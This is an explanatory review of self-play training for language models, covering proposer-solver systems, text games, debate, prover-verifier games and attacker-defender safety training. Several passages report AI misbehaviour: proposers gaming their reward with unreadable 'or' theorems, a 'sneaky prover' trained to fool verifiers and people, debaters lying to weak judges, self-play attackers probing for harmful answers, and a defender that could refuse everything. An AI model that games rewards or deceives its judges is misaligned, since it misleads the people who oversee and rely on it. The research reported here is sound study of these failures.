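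This is not a zero-sum game. If the solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is p. Using the measured solve rate, the two rewards add up to 1 for every problem that the solver solves at least once, but to 0 for a problem it never solves. In a zero-sum game, the proposer would do best by writing impossible problems. Here both roles lose from them, although their interests conflict over how difficult the other problems should be. (Absolute Zero also deducts points for wrong answers and formatting errors, which doesn't change this.)

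A proposer can earn a high reward with a problem that is hard for the solver but teaches it nothing useful. In chess, by contrast, an opponent that wins has found a weakness in the learner's play.

### What decides whether an answer is right

Absolute Zero checks answers by running Python code. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to work out one of the three from the others. Suppose a program sorts a list and removes the smallest number, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [2, 3]. The solver might have to predict the output, find any input that gives [2, 3], or write a suitable program from several examples. In the last case, the program must also work on examples the solver hasn't seen, so memorising the visible ones isn't enough.

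A problem enters training only if its program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice. Zhao and colleagues supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote the rest.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on code and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6%. In mathematics alone, however, three of the four models trained on human-selected mathematics problems scored above Absolute Zero's 39.1%. Larger coding models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

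In R-Zero, another system from 2025, the proposer writes mathematics questions and the solver answers each one several times. No program checks the answers, so training treats the most common one as correct. If s is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward is min(s, 1 − s) minus a penalty for repetition. Before the penalty, the reward is highest when half the answers match. This method can reinforce repeated mistakes. If six of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, training rewards that answer and penalises any correct ones.

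Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, report how both systems affected two general models. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4% | 52.7% |
| R-Zero | 49.1% | 54.7% |

R-Zero did better despite its less reliable check, perhaps because it practised mathematics while Absolute Zero practised code. With three tests of general reasoning included, Absolute Zero was slightly ahead on the larger model.

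In SPICE, also from 2025, the proposer bases its questions on documents that the solver can't read. The documents add facts and topics that the model's questions might not otherwise cover.

Formal mathematics offers the strictest check, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each attempted proof. STP, a system from 2025, writes new conjectures based on theorems it has already proved and then tries to prove them. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, can also train on invented problems while it works on a difficult one. A Gemini language model writes these problems and does not change during the training.

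### New skills or old knowledge

Absolute Zero's training contained no mathematics problems, yet its models improved more in mathematics than in coding. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B model's mathematics score rose from 27.5% to 38.4%, while the developer's instruction-trained version of that model scored 37.0%. The similar scores from such different kinds of training suggest that both mostly drew out knowledge the model already had from pretraining.

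The results by model size support the same conclusion. The 14-billion-parameter coding model's mathematics score rose from 20.2% to 43.0%, while the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. The larger model's lower starting score probably understated what it could do. Llama 3.1 8B, which started much lower, gained only 3.2 points overall, though it gained only 4.5 when trained on human-selected problems.

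Pretraining also shapes which questions a model writes. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several models to write 1,000 questions without examples, and found that each model covered a different range of topics. They measured variety with a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. DeepSeek-V4's questions scored 12.0, while questions written with an existing dataset as a guide scored 29.1. A proposer without a dataset to guide it may therefore never produce questions about much of what a solver needs to learn.

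A more direct test compares a model's success rate on single attempts with the share of problems it can solve in several attempts. Training that only makes existing skills more reliable should raise the first but not the second. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for R-Zero training on a 4-billion-parameter model. Between rounds 2 and 4, single-attempt accuracy rose from 41.6% to 43.0%, and the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose from 73.8% to 75.4%. By round 15, the two figures had fallen to 28.9% and 55.6%. The early gains are too small to show that the model learned new skills, and continued training clearly reduced the range of problems it could solve.

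### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied much longer training. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, tries to prove a fixed set of theorems in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. They chose 3,323 problems, from school to undergraduate level, and removed many that were too easy or that they had reason to think false.

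The system has three roles, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B:

- The solver attempts every target theorem and every invented one eight times. It learns from correct proofs of theorems that it proved in no more than half its attempts.
- The proposer receives a target that the solver has never proved and writes a simpler, related theorem.
- The guide scores the invented theorem for relevance and clarity. It does not change during training.

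The proposer's reward is the product of a difficulty score and the guide's score:

R = R_solve · R_guide.

R_solve is zero if all eight attempts fail or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise it is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate. The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and adds a redundancy mark of 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions. Its score is

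R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

but a complexity of 3 or 4 automatically makes it zero.

Suppose the solver proves an invented theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide rates its relevance 4 and its complexity 1, with no unnecessary assumptions. R_solve is 0.75 and R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The reward is their product, 4.5, before the system rescales it within the batch. A harder theorem with a rambling conclusion earns nothing, because when the scores are multiplied, difficulty can't make up for irrelevance or a lack of clarity.

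### What the longer runs achieved

Bailey and colleagues counted a target as solved once the system had found a proof at any point in training. To estimate how many it would eventually solve, they fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the number of answers generated so far, R₀ is the starting solve rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid and B determine where the curve rises and how steeply. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher than that of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried. Self-Guided Self-Play passed that method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

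After generating 6.3 million answers, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each target. But the smaller model had generated about 1,900 answers per target, counting its work on invented theorems, and had trained on the targets. The result shows how far a small model can get on a fixed set of problems with a lot of computation, not that it had become the better prover in general.

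The system also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. This is better evidence of progress beyond the original model's reach than a higher average score would be. However, the system used 8 million generated answers, compared with 4 million for reinforcement learning. The comparison also favours the system because it includes only targets that one reinforcement learning run missed, and a second run of the same method would probably solve a few of them by luck.

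When the researchers removed the guide, the fitted ceiling fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, because the estimates varied by about that much when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The 1.6-point gap is not much larger, but the version with the guide was ahead throughout training.

Without the guide, the invented theorems had conclusions nearly ten times the normal length, and more than 80% ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. A solver can prove "A or B or C" by proving just one of the three, so such a theorem can be hard to read but possible to prove. The solver had more theorems to learn from without the guide but solved fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's rubric after looking for flaws in an earlier run, and it assigns a score of zero to conclusions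 with several unrelated "or" clauses. The theorems invented with the guide therefore look normal partly because of a human correction, so the solve rates are the better test of whether the guide helps.

When the proposer saw no unsolved targets and had no guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer still produced many difficult theorems, but they didn't help with the targets. The system did much better when the proposer saw the targets but still had no guide, so seeing the targets mattered more than having a guide. A proposer that saw the targets but never learned, as in AlphaProof, also beat reinforcement learning. It did worse than a learning proposer that saw the targets but had no guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the fixed proposer wrote.

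Bailey and colleagues also compared their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, with STP, which bases new theorems on solved problems rather than unsolved ones. Self-Guided Self-Play moved ahead after about a million generated answers, so a shorter experiment would have favoured STP.

### Five explanations for stalling and collapse

Proposer-solver training often improves a model for a few rounds and then stops helping or makes it worse. Researchers in 2026 offered several explanations, which lead to different predictions.

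| Explanation | Expected warning sign | Expected remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer games its reward | Problems become strange while the proposer's reward stays high | Score the quality of problems |
| The solver loses its randomness | Solve rates gather at 0 and 1, and the proposer's reward disappears | Train the solver in a way that keeps its answers varied |
| Bad problems get through the filter | Answers agree more but are less often correct | Filter problems more strictly |
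| The variety of problems is only apparent | Old solution methods return in new wording | Compare solution methods across all rounds |
| Nothing learnable is left | Each round becomes easy to predict from the one before | Stop, or add outside problems |

Bailey and colleagues found evidence for the first two. The runaway "or" clauses are an example of a gamed reward. In another run, they trained the solver with CISPO, a method that compares answers to the same problem much as GRPO does. The solver soon gave nearly the same answer every time it tried a problem, so it solved each problem either always or never. The proposer earns nothing in either case, so it stopped learning. The system did no better than CISPO without invented problems. The two failures need different remedies, because a guide can't help when every problem already has a difficulty score of zero.

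In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that filtering matters more than the reward. Their solver predicted the output of programs written in Python or in a small artificial language in which every program has one definite result. The reward was based either on the program's actual output or on the share of the solver's 16 answers that agreed. The filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same result twice.

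| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Correct output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct output | Off | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Even rewarding agreement worked with the filter. Without it, the solver could earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer 16 times. In Python, rewarding correct outputs failed too, because the proposer wrote programs whose results changed from run to run and so had no stable correct answer. In the artificial language, which has no such programs, the solver rewarded for correct outputs stayed near its starting accuracy.

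Even a small leak in the filter made the developers' measurements misleading. When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between agreement and real accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy in Python held up until the leak was much larger. Pu and colleagues also found that when the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no filter, checking the proposer's problems against real outputs sped up collapse. Their explanation is that clean, well-structured problems made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer, right or wrong.

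Their claim that no reward is enough without a filter applies only to the rewards they tested. They gave the proposer a reward of 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, even when p was zero, so the proposer got the highest reward for problems that the solver never solved. Absolute Zero's reward for those problems would have been zero.

Li and colleagues blame repetition that the usual penalties miss. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch, but the proposer can reuse a question in a later batch or turn a problem about chickens and rabbits into the same problem about cars and wheels. In their runs, the penalty fell while real repetition rose. Their system, R-Diverse, translates each question into a program that would solve it and compares that program with those from all earlier rounds. It reached 52.6% on the 4-billion-parameter model, against 49.1% for R-Zero, and kept improving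 for five rounds. R-Diverse also mixed old problems back into the solver's training, so the scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from greater variety.

Wang and colleagues instead ask whether a round contains anything new. They train a small language model on the text of the previous round, then calculate

C = average difficulty of predicting the new round − average difficulty of predicting the previous round.

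If the small model's average error per token is 2.3 on the new text and 2.0 on the old, C is 0.3. In the paper's R-Zero run, C reached zero at round 3, and accuracy peaked at round 4 and clearly declined from round 9. Across six methods, C fell below the warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping training once C had stayed below that level for two rounds raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. After the paper's own method stopped, adding selected outside problems raised its mathematics average by another 2.1 points. This is what one would expect if the model had used up what it could learn from itself. However, C measures novelty rather than usefulness, so it would also be high for gibberish and, at first, for a sudden increase in theorems full of "or" clauses.

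### Where the explanations conflict

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether a strict filter is enough. Bailey and colleagues' theorems had to pass through Lean, which accepts only valid proofs, yet the proposer still produced useless theorems when it had no guide. This conflicts less with the results in Python than it seems to, because the studies measured different things. Bailey and colleagues counted every target ever solved, a total that can't fall, and it rose less without the guide. Pu and colleagues were trying to explain a collapse in accuracy. They also found that learning reached a ceiling with the filter on, which they attributed to the proposer's limited supply of new problems. A strict filter can therefore keep a model from learning wrong answers, but it doesn't ensure that the problems are worth learning from.

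Filtering for valid problems may not prevent a decline over longer runs. When Wang and colleagues ran their comparison methods for 15 rounds, all of them improved, levelled off and then got worse. These methods included Absolute Zero, which checks its programs, and R-Diverse, which tracks repetition. Greater variety may therefore postpone the decline without removing its cause.

They also found that neither the solver's randomness nor the variety of its wording gave a reliable warning. This is evidence against loss of randomness being the first cause in their R-Zero run. The number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 at the peak to 1.4 at the end, but mostly after accuracy had started to drop. The finding is weaker evidence against Li and colleagues' view, because they had argued that measures of wording miss the repetition that matters.

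Yu and colleagues saw similar limits in self-training on existing problems, where a model learns from its own most common answers. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, then gained little or got worse. They suspect that mistakes in those answers accumulated. Since the model didn't invent these problems, invented problems can't be the only reason such methods stall.

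These experiments used different tasks, models and measures of success, so they cannot show which cause is most common. But they suggest that a developer should check separately whether the problems are valid, whether they are useful and whether the solver still gives varied answers, because the training reward can be high even if any of these checks fails.

Most of this research concerns code and mathematics, where programs can check at least some of the answers. Bailey and colleagues note that for other tasks, the proposer would have to supply both a problem and a way to judge answers. Yu and colleagues tested nine AI judges on 150 comparisons designed to reveal whether length, formatting or a confident tone misled them. Without a rubric, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. With a rubric, it rose to between 64% and 84%, so a solver trained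 on their judgments would still learn from many mistakes.

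## Opponents made of language: text games, debate and trained critics

The rules of a game determine who wins, so a model that learns by playing doesn't need invented problems or an answer key. Several groups have trained language models on text games, then tested them on mathematics and other reasoning tasks not included in that training.

### Adversarial Taboo

In Adversarial Taboo, two copies of a model talk about a secret word that only one of them, the attacker, knows. The attacker may not say the word and wins if the defender says it without realising. The defender wins by announcing a correct guess and loses by announcing a wrong one. A program can decide the winner by searching the conversation for the word.

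*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained two open models on this game. The models could not follow the rules reliably, so they first imitated games that GPT-4 had played against itself. They then went through three rounds of self-play and learned from the winners' moves. The researchers mixed in ordinary question-and-answer examples to preserve the models' general abilities. The table gives the geometric mean of scores on eight tests, mostly of reasoning.

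| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Imitating GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then ordinary examples | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

Self-play scored only about one point higher than the same amount of imitation followed by ordinary examples. Much of the total gain came from GPT-4's games and the ordinary examples.

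Cheng and colleagues also tried two guessing games without an adversary. After self-play on these, LLaMA-2-7B scored 47.8 and 48.8, below its starting score. They see this as support for adversarial games. However, one of the two games covered only cities, while Taboo drew on a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so the range of topics may matter as much as the competition.

### SPIRAL's three games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used tic-tac-toe, three-card Kuhn poker, and a negotiation over resources such as wood and gold. One network played both sides, writing out its reasoning and then its move on each turn. At the end of the game, each side received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

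Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL therefore adjusts each result R by subtracting b, the recent average for the same game g and the same side p:

A = R − b(g, p).

If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, b is 0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second. A win then counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without this adjustment, training became unstable, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

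The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Original | Imitating a larger model's games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
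| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, with little or no training in answering questions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two already had such training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The games may therefore have drawn out abilities that other training also draws out, as seems to have happened with Absolute Zero's programming problems.

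Liu and colleagues also replaced the model's copy of itself with a fixed opponent. Training against random moves failed. Training against a version of Google's Gemini helped at first, but the gains levelled off, while the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. In self-play, the model won 51% to 52% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. A likely reason the gains from Gemini levelled off is that the model had found ways to beat it that were of no use elsewhere. The flattening of the win-probability curve can't explain it, because the slope at 62.5% is still 94% of its maximum.

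To find out what might carry over from poker to mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in games and in solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. In poker, it might compare losing one chip by folding with losing two by calling, and in algebra it might try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It calculated expected value in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures make transfer plausible, but they don't show that a habit learned in the games caused the higher scores.

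### Whether the gains hold up

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains in *Stratagem* when they ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average across the same eight tests rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 10.5 in the original paper. Half of the gain came from Minerva Math alone. Accuracy on AMC-23, a set of competition problems, fell from 50% to 45%, whereas the original paper reported a 19-point rise. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best results from SPIRAL, and they used fewer processors.

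Their own method, which uses GPT-4 to grade the reasoning in each game, averaged 43.3% on these tests. A rule such as "King beats Queen" gets a low grade because it applies only to cards, while listing cases and calculating expected values gets a high one. The grades change how strongly the model learns from a win or loss. This brings back a learned judge, which the game had made unnecessary, and a model could learn to sound abstract without reasoning better.

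*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much self-play adds once a model has learned from a stronger one. Each model first copied the play of a 32-billion-parameter teacher in SPIRAL's three games, then continued with self-play. In a separate run, each model copied the same teacher's solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems. The table gives averages over 13 tests.

| Model | Original | Copying the teacher's games | Copying, then self-play | Copying solutions to other problems |
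|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 53.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 61.8% |

Self-play added between 0.2 and 1.9 points. For Qwen3-4B-Base, copying the teacher had already added 15.1 points, and ordinary problems worked as well as games. Mistral's model gained nothing from the three games but over ten points from ordinary problems. This suggests that self-play adds little when a good teacher is available, though it is not a strict replication, because a model that has just learned from a strong teacher has less left to gain.

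More games help somewhat. Li and colleagues had language models write 26 new ones. A coding mistake could have rewarded the wrong player, so a second model rewrote each game from its description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions produced different results. With these games and a new way of estimating the average result b, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points to what copying achieved. The researchers did not compare this with the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary checkable problems, so it is unclear whether the opponent matters.

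According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another system, MARSHAL, trained on cooperative and competitive games and improved at reasoning tasks that several models work on together. The survey also warns that skills from self-play can be brittle and that improvement in games with several agents may not be steady.

### Sutskever's assessment

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he had found self-play interesting because it can create models using computation but no data. But he called the traditional form, in which agents compete with each other, "too narrow" because he thought it develops only skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy, along with some social skills.

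Sutskever offered no experiment of his own to test this view. SPIRAL's results are evidence against its strictest version, since SPIRAL's models improved at mathematics without practising it. The small gains in later experiments fit the view better.

He also thought that self-play had come to be used in a different form, in debate, prover-verifier training and models rewarded for finding mistakes in another model's work. In these methods the models compete over the answer itself, so improvement doesn't have to transfer from poker to mathematics.

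### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The agents train by self-play to win.

The hope is that honesty is the best strategy because lies are easier to refute than the truth. Suppose a debater claims to know the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The opponent asks for the totals of the first and second halves. The judge can check that these add up to the original claim, so if that claim is false, at least one of the new totals must be false. The opponent picks that half and asks again. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge can look it up. Honest play by both sides is an equilibrium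 because a debater who lies about the total always loses to an opponent who can find the error, and no opponent can catch a debater who tells the truth.

Irving and colleagues express the advantage in terms of complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks a proposed answer can settle questions in a class called NP, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger. It includes many questions about who can force a win in a game. Without a debate, a judge would have to examine every possible reply by Black to confirm that White can force a win. In a debate, the opposing debater chooses Black's best replies, so the judge needs to follow only one line of play.

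Real debaters aren't perfect. In the example with the numbers, an opponent might know that the total is wrong without knowing where the error is. If the liar gave a false total for only one half in each round, and the opponent had to guess which half to challenge, the debate would reach the false number about once in a thousand attempts, and the liar would win the rest.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could only reveal real pixels, so the experiment tested whether competition leads debaters to reveal useful evidence, not whether a judge can recognize false arguments.

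### When debate helps the judge

Later experiments used questions about long stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reviews earlier work in which people debated for one or two turns and judges' accuracy did not improve significantly. In the paper's own experiment, judges could question the debaters between turns, debaters could support their arguments with quotations, and debate helped. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the 2023 researchers attributed the different result to longer debates, the judges' questions, and the judges' being unable to read any of the story.

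In the 2024 paper, the researchers also trained the debaters. The debaters could see the story but the judge could not, and each debater had to argue for the right answer exactly half the time. Training them to win made the judge more accurate, though it would have made the judge less accurate if misleading arguments had worked best. Because the researchers assigned the positions, as in the 2023 project, neither experiment tested whether debaters free to choose an answer would choose the true one.

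When the judge can't see a story, a debater can quote from it, but in mathematics the judge may already have the whole problem and still be unable to solve it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in earlier tests on mathematics, coding and logic, debate brought smaller gains over consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent. The paper examines whether debate can give a weak judge a more accurate signal for rewarding a stronger model when the answers are checkable, and its title indicates that debate can.

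*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) examined whether debate leads judges to the truth despite their prior beliefs. For groups of people with weighted votes, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028). This was the best of several ways to combine judgments, so the figure may overstate the usual benefit. Debate produced no comparable gain for weaker language models in most settings, and it sometimes made them less accurate. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help either.

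The two 2026 papers don't necessarily contradict each other, since a judge may find it easier to follow an argument about a checkable answer than to give up a prior belief. But people can't judge millions of debates, so large-scale training would need AI judges, and the evidence for them is weaker than for human judges.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

A correct solution is of limited use if nobody can tell that it is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. They found that training a model only to give correct answers can make its solutions less legible. Their remedy repeats three steps:

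1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the helpful prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Another, the sneaky prover, learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.

In the next round, the verifier trains on the new solutions. Suppose it had rated a sneaky solution with a hidden arithmetic mistake 90% likely to be correct. The known answer shows that the solution is wrong, so the verifier learns to give similar solutions a lower score. An ordinary reward model has no opponent looking for its errors. The helpful prover has to write solutions that even a small model can distinguish from good fakes.

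During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People who checked solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though the provers had trained against a small model rather than people.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The method therefore produces one model whose solutions are easy to check and another that is good at deceiving people. Developers would release only the helpful model, but the result shows that training against a small verifier doesn't make every convincing solution trustworthy.

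A later system, SPC (2025), applies a similar idea to individual steps of reasoning. One copy of a model inserts subtle mistakes, and another, the critic, learns to find them. Liu and colleagues point out that SPC still depends on tasks that people defined in advance.

### Attackers and defenders

Developers often make chatbots safer by collecting prompts that led to harmful answers and training the model to refuse them. The model may then learn to refuse those prompts without learning to handle new ones, much as a player who trains against one fixed opponent can learn to beat only that opponent. Developers can instead train an attacker alongside the model, so that the attacks change as the defences improve.

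In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Mickel Liu and others had a single model alternate between attacker and defender while another language model judged whether each answer was safe. They report that the attacker found a wider variety of weaknesses than one trained against a fixed defender, and that the defender was more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker.

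In theory, training could reach an equilibrium in which no prompt gets a harmful answer from the defender. But researchers can't check every prompt, and the guarantee would cover only what the judge recognises as harmful. In Go, nine rounds of such training still left KataGo open to new attacks. A defender could also become safe by refusing everything, so training must also reward helpful answers to harmless requests.

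### The judge's part

An opponent makes the judge's job easier, but the judge still has to decide who is right. Suppose one step of a 40-step proof is wrong. A judge working alone might have to check all 40 steps, but with a good opponent the judge has to check only the step that the opponent disputes. If the judge can't tell whether that step is valid, the objection doesn't help, and a dishonest opponent could win by disputing a correct step. Debate can therefore raise, but not remove, the limit that Karpathy described, which depends on what people can recognise.

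What a model learns from a contest also depends on who or what decides the winner. In text games a program applies the rules, so the result is reliable, but winning at tic-tac-toe is not the developers' ultimate goal. Prover-verifier training uses known answers, so it has the same limits as other checkable rewards until someone applies the trained verifier to problems without them. Debates on open questions and contests over safety are closer to what developers want from a chatbot, but the winner depends on a person's or a model's opinion. As the opponent improves, it will then get better at exploiting the judge's mistakes as well as the learner's, as in the preference game.
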